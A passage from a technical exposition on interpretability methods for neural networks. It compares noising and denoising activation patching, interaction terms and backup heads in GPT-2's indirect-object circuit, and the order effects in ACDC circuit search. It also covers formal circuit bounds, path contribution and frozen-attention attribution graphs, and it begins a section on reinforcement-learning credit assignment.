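When a gate has inputs A and B and only A is patched, denoising misses A's effect at an AND gate because B is still corrupted. Noising misses it at an OR gate because B is still clean.

Denoising can also miss components that come early in a chain. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, but denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already includes the effect of everything before it.

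In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the asymmetry to classify connections in GPT-2 small. They ran automated circuit searches with noising and with denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only the noising search found it, OR if only the denoising search found it, and additive if both did. They then removed one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR connection did little damage. Removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one.

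The OR connections came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while the AND connections typically came from heads with different functions. The labels are reliable only if both searches return about the same number of connections. If the noising search returns many more, some additive connections will be mislabeled as AND.

### Direct and indirect effects

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the same four-run comparison from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable. Here the treatment is the prompt and the intermediate variable is the component M. Let a be the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one, and let Y(a, M(a′)) be the output when the network runs the clean prompt with M at its corrupted activation. They define

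PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′),

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)),

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′),

so that NIE = PIE + INT. Denoising measures PIE, the *pure indirect effect*, and noising measures NIE, the *natural indirect effect*. INT is the four-term interaction.

These names can be confusing because the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced the term "natural indirect effect", used it for the effect measured from the baseline. Pearl's natural indirect effect is the PIE of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who follow a convention from epidemiology because noising is the more common practice. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl also proved that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. The reverse direct effect is the change in output when the bypass goes from clean back to corrupted while the component stays clean. Subtracting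 it adds the bypass's last-in effect to the component's first-in effect, and with two parts this sum telescopes to the total effect.

Denoising can make an important component look useless, because it measures the component's effect while the rest of the network processes the corrupted prompt. Calling this effect "pure" does not mean that it is the component's true effect or that noising contaminates it.

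Measuring both directions takes about twice as many runs as measuring one. All components can share the same clean and corrupted runs, so for the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, each pair of prompts needs 290 runs instead of 146.

### When the interaction is small

The size of the interaction depends on how far the patch moves the component, how far the change of prompt moves the bypass, and how sharply the later layers curve between the four runs. Let δ(M) and δ(B) be the changes in the outputs of the component and the bypass, and let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream into the output score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

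INT = δ(M)ᵀ H δ(B),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the residual streams in the four runs. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ(M)‖ × ‖δ(B)‖ × (the largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram).

Suppose the residual stream is a single number z and Ψ(z) = z². If the component moves from 0 to 1 and the bypass from 0 to 2, the interaction is 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4. The formula also gives 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, because the second derivative of z² is 2. The interaction is zero if either the component or the bypass stays the same, or if their effects on Ψ add, as they do when Ψ is linear.

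Ψ includes the choice of output score, so that choice can create an interaction between components. A *logit* is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before converting scores to probabilities. Suppose the right answer starts 4 logits behind its only rival, and two components each narrow the gap by 2. The effects add in logits, but in probabilities the first component raises the answer's chance from 2% to 12% and the second raises it from 12% to 50%, whichever order they come in. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the difference between two logits most, partly because it is nearly a linear function of the residual stream.

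Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by their average effect, once for noising and once for denoising. One task was *indirect object identification*, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another was the greater-than task, in which the model has to complete an event's end year so that it is later than the start year. The table gives the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

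| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification | The names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | The start year now ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object identification | Three different names replace the originals | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
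| Indirect object identification | Three different names replace the originals | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The start year now ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

When the prompts are very similar, the direction hardly affects the ranking. In the last two rows, noising and denoising give very different lists of important heads.

The problem would be easy to miss on a common benchmark. Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these programs and found practically no interaction in 99 of them. Even in the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Tracr stores each variable in its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so most effects are additive. A patching method that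 recovers these circuits may still fail in a trained network.

### Three patterns in one circuit

Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small in 2022. In the example sentence, several early heads (duplicate token, previous token and induction heads) detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads then make later heads attend less to the repeated name, which is the subject of the sentence. Name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Backup name movers can take over some of this copying, and negative name movers lower the score of the correct answer.

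Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 26 heads of the circuit on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair replaces the names with three different ones, so no name appears twice. The score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. L9H9 stands for head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | First-in (denoising) | Interaction | Last-in (noising) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
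| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1.43 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 0.31 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 0.60 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 0.55 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | −1.43 |

The last column is the Shapley value of the head when the bypass is the only other part. For L9H9 this value is 1.43, but restoring the head in a corrupted run gains 2.575, and corrupting it in a clean run loses only 0.294. Using the Shapley value to predict that loss would overestimate it almost fivefold. For L9H6, the prediction would even have the wrong sign, because corrupting this head improves the model's answer.

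Three patterns emerge from the signs of the first-in effect and the interaction:

- *Backup compensation*: the head helps on its own, but the interaction is negative, so it matters less when the rest of the network is working. The name movers and most of the backup name movers fit this pattern.
- *Context-specific mechanisms*: the first-in effect is close to zero and the interaction is positive. The early heads and the S-inhibition heads contribute mainly when other heads can use their information.
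- *Harmful mechanisms*: the first-in effect is negative and the interaction is positive, so the rest of the network partly offsets the harm. Both negative name movers fit this pattern.

Each direction therefore misses different heads. Four of the backup heads, which behave much like name movers, rank between 4th and 12th of the 144 heads under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising. L9H9 falls from 1st under denoising to 12th under noising. Noising places all nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads in the top 26, while denoising places only L5H5 there, at 19th. The corrupted prompt has no repetition for the early heads to detect, and restoring one of them cannot help the name movers copy "Mary" from a prompt that doesn't contain that name.

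A corrupted prompt closer to the clean one would make noising and denoising agree, but patching would then test a narrower question. When the names swap places, both prompts contain a repeated name, so heads that detect repetition respond similarly to both. Under noising, none of the four induction heads then ranks in the top 26, not even L5H5, which ranked 2nd with the other corruption. Agreement between noising and denoising shows only that the interaction is small for that pair of prompts.

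The averages also hide variation between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the first-in effect across prompt pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### From single heads to groups

Researchers often use the scores of individual heads to choose a group, then corrupt the whole group at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the damage to the output from corrupting a group C is

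damage(C) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T),

where the first sum runs over the components M in C and the second over all groups T of two or more components within C. The *cross-interaction* xINT of a pair is the damage from corrupting both components minus the damage from corrupting each separately. It measures damage instead of output, so its sign is the reverse of the four-term interaction's. An AND gate has a cross-interaction of −1 and an OR gate one of +1. A group of 26 heads has more than 67 million such terms, none of which appear in the scores of single heads.

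In GPT-2 small, corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowers the score by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The drop was smaller with all heads corrupted on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Corrupting only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the score by 1.44, so if the effects were additive, corrupting all 144 would lower it by 6.19. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52, which reduces the total to 3.68, apart from rounding.

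We can rewrite these results as a two-part system that starts with every head corrupted and restores one group at a time.

| Order of restoration | Credit to the circuit | Credit to the other heads |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit, then other heads | 2.24 | 1.44 |
| Other heads, then circuit | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Average | 3.50 | 0.18 |

The 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit works and push the model towards the wrong name when it doesn't. Averaging nearly cancels the two effects, as in an XOR system, so the heads' credit of 0.18 could lead someone to treat them as irrelevant.

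Cross-interactions between individual heads can also distinguish relationships that look alike in the single-head results. The early heads and the negative name movers both have positive interactions with the rest of the network. But all 36 pairs of an early head and an S-inhibition head have negative cross-interactions, as expected when one head needs the other's output, while all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive ones. Corrupting the S-inhibition head L8H6 halves the harm done by both negative name movers, so these heads do harm partly because of the information they receive, and the positive sign does not indicate a backup in this case.

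The greater-than circuit, which researchers had described as a chain of MLPs, contains a more ordinary backup. Ablating MLP1 alone causes damage of 0.374 and ablating MLP2 alone causes 0.517, but ablating both causes 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. In a pure chain, the joint damage would be smaller than that sum.

### Compensation after ablation

In *self-repair*, other components make up for part of an ablated component's contribution. An early study named this the Hydra effect and, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, found that it offset about 70% of the loss. Self-repair makes a component's last-in effect smaller than its normal contribution.

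Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how backup heads compensate for the loss of name movers in the circuit for indirect object identification. Removing the three name movers reduced the score only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

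To test whether the backups caused the recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the backups at their original outputs. The score fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups' output had contributed to the recovery.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much the noising effect of each of the eight heads grows after the name movers are removed. Two heads account for about four-fifths of the total growth. L10H2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 goes from −0.36, where it hurts the answer, to 0.24, where it helps. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers barely change, even though their interactions with the rest of the network are negative. A negative interaction therefore shows that a head matters less when the network is intact, but it doesn't identify which other head duplicates its work.

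Gong and colleagues propose conditional co-ablation, a method that finds candidate backup heads directly. The analyst first names a primary set of components. The method then ablates every other head, once with the primary set in place and once without it, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows when the set is absent. Gong and colleagues prove that this change in effect equals the sum of all the interactions linking the head to members of the primary set. They also prove that no score based only on a head's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

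The ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with an accuracy of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score from the intact model alone was 0.665. When Gong and colleagues instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, accuracy fell to 0.40, so the method was responding to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general. The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Across 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism in GPT-2 small, the scores agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. On eight other models, heads chosen by the method completed a circuit better than random heads, but they beat each model's next most important induction heads, a stricter comparison, on only five.

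Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They studied four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They set the signal in these core neurons to levels between its value for a true statement and its value for a matching false one. The level λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the opposite signal. At each level they measured E, the contribution of units later in the network.

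If a unit switched on only after the core failed, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line,

E = own + γλ,

where "own" is the unit's contribution at the midpoint and γ is the strength of its coupling to the core. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so the unit contributed more as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. The examples they examine most closely already push against the verdict in the intact model, so ablating the core mainly releases that opposition.

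Lines fitted at three levels explained 65% to 91% of the variation in contributions at two intermediate levels, depending on the model. This makes a sudden switch unlikely within that range, although another smooth curve might fit equally well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the method could test in the name circuit followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

On this account, measured self-repair depends partly on the ablation method. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average corresponds to a different λ for each prompt, so two studies can change the same component by different amounts.

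Whether a second component switches on or stops resisting matters little for dividing credit, because its contribution depends on the first in both cases. The distinction matters more for finding such components. Ahmad and colleagues partly predicted the strength of the coupling from the model's weights by comparing what the core writes to the residual stream with what the other unit reads from it, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. This does not contradict the proof by Gong and colleagues, which concerns scores computed for one component at a time, because the comparison uses the weights of a pair.

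### Model size

Larger models may compensate less. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data in the same order. They ablated heads that retrieve the correct name until the heads' direct contribution fell by 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model compensated for the entire loss, while in the 12-billion-parameter model about 0.38 logits of it reached the output.

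Gupta and colleagues split the compensation into three terms. *Suppression release* comes from heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict, but lower it less when the signal weakens. The *backup response* is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs. The third term comes from the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the output. The table shows results, in logits, from a second experiment on new prompts. Subtracting the three terms from the lost contribution gives the remaining harm, apart from rounding.

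| Model | Lost contribution | Suppression release | Backup response | Normalisation | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

The two smaller models both perform slightly better after the ablation than before it, mostly because of suppression release in Pythia-410M and backups in Pythia-1B.

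In the largest model, holding the backups at their original outputs increased the harm by about 0.30 logits, although the net change across the remaining heads was only 0.07. Backups can therefore be active even when the net response is small. Gupta and colleagues suggest that increases and decreases in different heads may cancel, but they have not tested this.

Weaker compensation in a larger model doesn't imply weaker interactions overall. In the GPT-2 family, noising and denoising disagreed more in the larger models than in the small one. The two studies also measure different things. Gupta and colleagues compare a head's direct contribution with the harm that reaches the output, while a first-in effect also includes what later layers do with the head's signal.

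Most of these tests use small or older open models, and none covers a current frontier model. Much of the detail comes from a single task in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Even within Pythia, the source of the compensation differs between model sizes, so a researcher can't use figures from an old model to correct a noising score in a new one and would have to measure both directions again.

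## Finding a circuit path by path

Patching a component shows how much it matters but not which later components use its output. An attention head might affect the model's prediction directly, or only through another head that uses its output. *Path patching* separates these routes by corrupting the signal between two chosen components while the rest of the network processes the clean prompt.

### From sender to receiver

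Kevin Wang and colleagues used path patching to map the name circuit in GPT-2 small, and they describe the procedure in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The path runs from a *sender* to a *receiver*:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and save the activations of all the heads.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's corrupted activation, holding every other head at its clean activation. Record what the receiver would now compute.
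3. Run the clean prompt once more, replace only the receiver's activation with the recorded one, and measure the change in the output.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route through them. The MLPs still respond to the change, so a route through an MLP counts as direct. The researchers measure a sender's direct effect on the prediction by choosing the final state of the residual stream as the receiver. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalised the method to arbitrary sets of paths in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023).

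Everything off the path stays clean, so path patching measures a last-in effect and can miss paths that duplicate each other.

To map a whole circuit, researchers work backwards from the output. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) first test every head as a sender to the output. The heads with large effects become the next receivers, and earlier heads become the senders. A head qualifies if its effect exceeds the average by a chosen number of standard deviations, from 1 to 2.5, with a stricter requirement in early layers. Since the cutoff depends on all the scores, one very strong head can keep a moderate one out of the circuit. The search is slow, but Andersen and colleagues made it 60% to 93% faster by first using a method that needs less computation to discard heads that seemed irrelevant.

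### ACDC and the order of removal

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for a circuit one edge at a time. An edge is a connection through which one component reads another's output. The algorithm starts with the full network and moves from the output towards the input. At each component it does the following for every incoming edge:

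1. Replace the signal on the edge with its value from a corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how much this increases the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the remaining graph.
3. If the increase is below a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five component types in the known circuit.

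The threshold limits the increase in divergence at each step but not the total. The increases telescope, so the final divergence is the sum of those the algorithm accepted. With τ = 0.01, a thousand removals that each add 0.009 would all pass and leave a divergence of 9.

The algorithm also tests each edge with the earlier removals still in place. Suppose edges A and B form an OR system, whose output is 1 if at least one of them is intact, and the algorithm removes an edge if doing so lowers the output by less than 0.5.

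| Order of tests | First test | Second test | Surviving edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Output stays at 1, so A goes | Output falls to 0, so B stays | B |
| B, then A | Output stays at 1, so B goes | Output falls to 0, so A stays | A |

When either of two edges is enough to produce the output, the one tested first looks useless, and removing it makes the other essential. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a tiny transformer that they built as an OR gate. ACDC dropped the first input it tested and kept the other. When the output needs both edges, as in an AND gate, ACDC keeps both in either order, because removing either one breaks the output.

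The order can also change the size of the circuit. Suppose the output needs either edge A alone or edges B and C together. If the search tests A first, it drops A and then has to keep both B and C. If it tests B or C first, it ends with A alone. *LAWFUL* (2026) deals with this by pruning in eight random orders and keeping the smallest result. Here, the chance that all eight orders miss the smaller circuit is 1 in 6,561. But the smallest result does not show that B and C are also enough without A.

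Order also matters in trained models. On a two-layer model, Conmy and colleagues got better results by visiting the heads in increasing order of their index, although the index is only a label. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also reports that the order significantly affects ACDC's performance.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on indirect object identification in GPT-2 by shuffling the heads within each layer while keeping the threshold at 0.00398.

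| Replacement for removed edges | Average edges in a circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values from a corrupted prompt | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |

About half of a typical circuit appeared in every run when the search used corrupted values, but only about a seventh did when it used zeros. A researcher who runs the search once cannot tell which edges would appear every time.

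### Many circuits or many mechanisms

Xi Chen and colleagues also searched for alternative circuits by penalising edges that an earlier circuit had used. They found two circuits that each solved the name task with 100% accuracy with everything else set to zero. The two shared only 96 of the 2,351 edges that appeared in either. The researchers conclude that the model has several distinct mechanisms for the same task.

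Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) interpret similar variation differently in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must predict D. They drew the words from four frequency bands and added a mixed control condition. Running ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models gave them 75 circuits. Circuits for rare words were larger and contained different edges, as if the models had a separate way of handling those words.

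Further tests did not support that explanation. Edges found for only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands did not break the computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that a greedy search has to choose among redundant edges, and that small differences in word frequency can change which ones it picks.

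A negative result like this could mean that the tests are too weak to find real differences. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components in six of these models, and their method detected the difference in all six. On the copying task, the method could still have missed accuracy advantages smaller than about 0.01 to 0.03, or specialisation at particular word positions.

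The two papers differ mainly on what makes mechanisms distinct. Low overlap and high accuracy show that different sets of edges are sufficient, but not that the edges compute different things. The swapping test checks this more directly, so the evidence for one shared computation is stronger on the copying task. That evidence does not establish whether the same is true of the name task, where the circuits also had to work with the rest of the network set to zero.

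The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of every component that has an edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the edges the search selected.

One recommendation is to repeat the search and keep the edges that most runs select. This identifies stable edges but can fail on redundant ones. In a two-edge OR system, where either edge is enough, the search keeps each edge in half of all random orders, so a majority vote might discard both and break the circuit.

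### Searching in both directions

Denoising is one way to find the missing edges. Hang Chen and colleagues sorted GPT-2's connections into AND, OR and additive ones. They show that the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour needs every AND edge, every additive edge and one edge from each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour also needs every additive edge, but it needs every OR edge and only one edge from each AND gate. Searching for the smallest working circuit therefore favours leaving out backups.

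A greedy noising search finds one edge of each OR gate, and which one it finds depends on the order in which it visits the edges. Methods that learn which edges to mask by gradient descent also tend to find one edge, which depends on their starting values. Methods that estimate every edge's effect from gradients at the clean prompt find neither, since masking one edge has no effect while the other is intact. A greedy denoising search has the corresponding problem with AND gates.

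Hang Chen and colleagues therefore combine noising and denoising when they test each edge. They compared 30 circuits found this way, using different random seeds, with circuits found by noising alone. On the name task, the combined method reduced the average difference between two 1,000-edge ACDC circuits by about 22 edges, and by about 90 for a mask-learning method. Removing the new circuits also did more damage, as expected if they include the backups. The new circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the old ones, so checking only this would not show the benefit.

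*Navigating by Old Maps* applies the gates to the open models Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. It translates circuits into logical clauses and counts the conflicts between tasks. When one task needs an edge that another needs removed, there is no conflict if the first task can use an alternative edge in an OR gate. Intersecting the two circuits would not reveal this. The paper also found that circuits changed substantially during fine-tuning, especially in the attention heads, so even a complete circuit may be out of date after further training.

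Measuring single edges in both directions still misses some interactions. Xi Chen and colleagues found a three-edge chain that runs from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. With everything else set to zero, the chain solves the name task 86.7% of the time. They then removed edges of this chain from the otherwise intact model.

| Edges of the chain left in place | Accuracy |
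|---|---|
| Three | 100% |
| Any two | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any one | 31.3–31.6% |
| None | 31.2% |

The three edges follow the same pattern as the smoke alarm that needs two of its three sensors. Removing one edge from the full model does almost nothing, and so does restoring one edge when all three are missing. Each edge would therefore seem irrelevant in both single-edge tests, although its Shapley value is about 23 percentage points. The chain also passes through L10H7, a negative name mover, so the chain's success in isolation may not reflect what it does in the intact model.

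### A bound instead of an average

ACDC averages the divergence over a sample of prompts, so a circuit can pass even if it fails badly on a few of them or on inputs nearby. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require the circuit's output to stay close to the model's for every input in a continuous region Z:

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for all z in Z,

where f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit with its missing parts held constant, and δ is the largest error allowed. To prove this, they join the network to a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same input. They then use a verifier, a program that bounds what a network can output over a whole region, to bound the difference.

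They can also fix the input and let the removed components take any values possible on inputs from the region. This guards against a circuit that works only with the corrupted activations the researcher happened to sample.

Order still matters when a bound replaces the average, because the basic search tests components one by one in a given sequence. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components whose outputs combine by XOR, so two identical outputs cancel. Component 1 outputs x₂, components 2 and 3 output x₁, components 4 and 5 output x₁ XOR x₂, and component 6 always outputs 0. The whole system therefore outputs x₂.

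| Type of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | 1 |

A search that removes one component at a time cannot shrink the circuit of components 1, 2 and 3, even though removing 2 and 3 together leaves component 1, which is enough on its own.

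This cannot happen if adding components never breaks a working circuit, a property that Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. If the circuit still worked without a pair of components, it would also work with one of them added back, so the search could have removed the other alone. Monotonicity doesn't make the result unique, because in an OR system each edge alone meets all four definitions of minimality.

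Hadad and colleagues tested their algorithms on standard image models from verification research. Circuits found by sampling could fail after extremely small changes to the input, while the circuits their algorithms found came with a proof for the chosen region. Their algorithms need more computation because each test requires a proof. A search that makes repeated passes until no single component can be removed may need a number of proofs proportional to the square of the number of components.

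### Complete Path Contribution

A circuit search decides which edges to keep but does not say how much each complete route from input to output contributes. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, divide the output among all the routes without removing any. They begin with integrated gradients, which moves all the inputs together from baseline to actual values. By the chain rule, an input's effect on the output is a sum over every route through the network, and the term for each route is the product of the derivatives along it. A path through one unit in each layer gets the credit

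C(path) = ∫₀¹ (∂A_L/∂A_{L−1}) × … × (∂A₁/∂A₀) × (dA₀/dα) dα,

where A_l is the activation of the path's unit in layer l, A₀ is the input and A_L the output. The inputs are at baseline when α = 0 and at their actual values when α = 1.

The credits are complete at every level. For any input, the credits of all paths from it sum to its integrated-gradients credit. For any unit, the credits of all paths through it sum to that unit's credit, and the credits of all paths together sum to the change in the output. A single path's score is mathematically the same as in an earlier method called influence paths. Liu and colleagues extended that method to any part of a network and added a fast search for the strongest paths.

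The toy network computes d = a + b − ab. Inputs a and b each reach d directly and through a hidden unit c, which multiplies them. With a baseline of zero, the path from a through c gets an attribution of ∫₀¹ (−1) × (αb) × a dα = −ab/2. The −1 is the effect of c on d, and αb is the effect of a on c at point α of the integration.

| Path | Path Contribution | Remove one | Keep one |
|---|---|---|---|
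| a → d | a | a | a |
| a → c → d | −ab/2 | −ab | 0 |
| b → c → d | −ab/2 | −ab | 0 |
| b → d | b | b | b |
| Sum | a + b − ab | a + b − 2ab | a + b |

Removing either path through c eliminates the whole product, so the sum of the two remove-one effects includes the product twice. Keeping only one path leaves nothing to multiply it by, so the sum of the keep-one effects doesn't include the product at all. The remove-one effect is a path's last-in effect, the keep-one effect is its first-in effect, and Path Contribution is the average of the two.

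It equals the Shapley value here because the network is multilinear once each path has its own copy of the input. Liu and colleagues state that the two can differ in general. The two would differ if c computed a²b, just as integrated gradients and the Shapley value differ on x²y.

Splitting an input's credit over its paths can reveal effects that cancel in its total. When a = −1 and b = 2, the direct path from a contributes −1 and its path through c contributes +1, so a's total credit is 0. But switching a on changes the output by −1 if b is off and by +1 if b is on.

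Liu and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. One unit in the first hidden layer was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3", because the strong positive and negative contributions among its 16,384 downstream paths nearly cancelled. They then compared gross contributions, which ignore signs, with net ones across the whole layer. The ratio of gross to net was about three times as large for paths as for single edges, and networks trained from three random seeds gave nearly the same result. Splitting a sum into smaller terms can never reduce its gross total, so the size of the increase is more informative than the fact that there was one.

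The digit network has about 1.6 billion paths, so Liu and colleagues needed a way to find the strongest without listing them all. Their search builds paths from the input one unit at a time. For each partial path, it calculates an upper limit on the contribution of any path that continues it, and it always extends the partial path with the highest limit. When the path with the highest limit is complete, no unexplored path can be stronger. In a 12-layer network with about 10²⁸ paths, the search found the strongest 100,000 in 11 minutes on a laptop.

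Fewer than 0.1% of the paths in the smaller network accounted for half of its output, but that can still be more than a million paths. The search has no worst-case guarantee on its running time. For GPT-2 small, one table of derivatives between single units would take 2.5 terabytes. For larger models, researchers have to work with groups of units or simplify the computation.

### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

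*Circuit tracing*, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2025, simplifies the computation by making the paths additive. As *WASD* (2026) explains, it first replaces parts of the model with components that are trained to imitate them and are easier to interpret. These components contain *features*, units that ideally each represent one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, the method then builds an *attribution graph*, whose edges show how much each feature contributes to later ones.

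To calculate an edge, it runs the prompt and then treats the attention patterns and normalisation factors as constants. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which uses an open implementation, gives the formula

edge = Σ f_s × J_s × g,

where f_s is what the source feature writes to layer s, J_s is the frozen map from there to the target's layer, and g is the direction that the target reads. The sum covers every layer to which the source writes. The frozen map is linear, so the contributions to a target add up and have no interactions. No ordering of the sources would change their credits.

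The interactions are still in the model. Suppose an attention head passes on p × x, where x is the information at an earlier word and p is the share of attention the head gives to that word. This is an AND system. When p and x are both 1, freezing p gives x a credit of 1 and gives nothing to whatever made the head attend to that word. The ordering "attention first, then information" gives the same result. The credits still sum to the output, so checking completeness does not reveal the omission.

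The name circuit contains such a case, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. A graph with frozen attention could show the name movers copying "Mary", but not how the S-inhibition heads lead them to attend to "Mary" instead of "John".

*DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to an image generator, acknowledges the same limitation. Its graphs show where information flows through attention but not why the model attends where it does, a harder problem the paper leaves to future work.

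*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) simplifies part of the problem by training a model further so that each head attends to far fewer words. It finds which heads carry an edge of the graph by blocking one head at a time and recalculating the edge. Across ten graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of words and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. The calculation still holds the attention patterns constant, so it identifies the heads that carry the information but does not show why they attend where they do. The results also describe the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

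A researcher can measure the interaction that freezing leaves out by treating a head's attention pattern and the information the head reads as separate parts, then comparing the same four runs used for a component and its bypass.

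## Splitting a reward over steps and over terms

Patching and circuit tracing are used to study trained networks. Reinforcement learning uses credit during training, so splitting it badly can change what the system learns to do. The learner, called an agent, follows a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It acts in steps until the episode ends, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards it collects. Often the only reward comes at the end, as when a program passes or fails its tests after hundreds of edits, and a designer may want to split that reward over the steps. A reward may also combine several terms, such as speed, fuel and safety, in which case the designer may also want to know how much each term contributed.

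### Credit in chronological order

The steps of an episode have a real order. Let V(t) be the expected return given the first t steps, if the agent follows its policy from there. The chronological credit of step t is

V(t) − V(t − 1).

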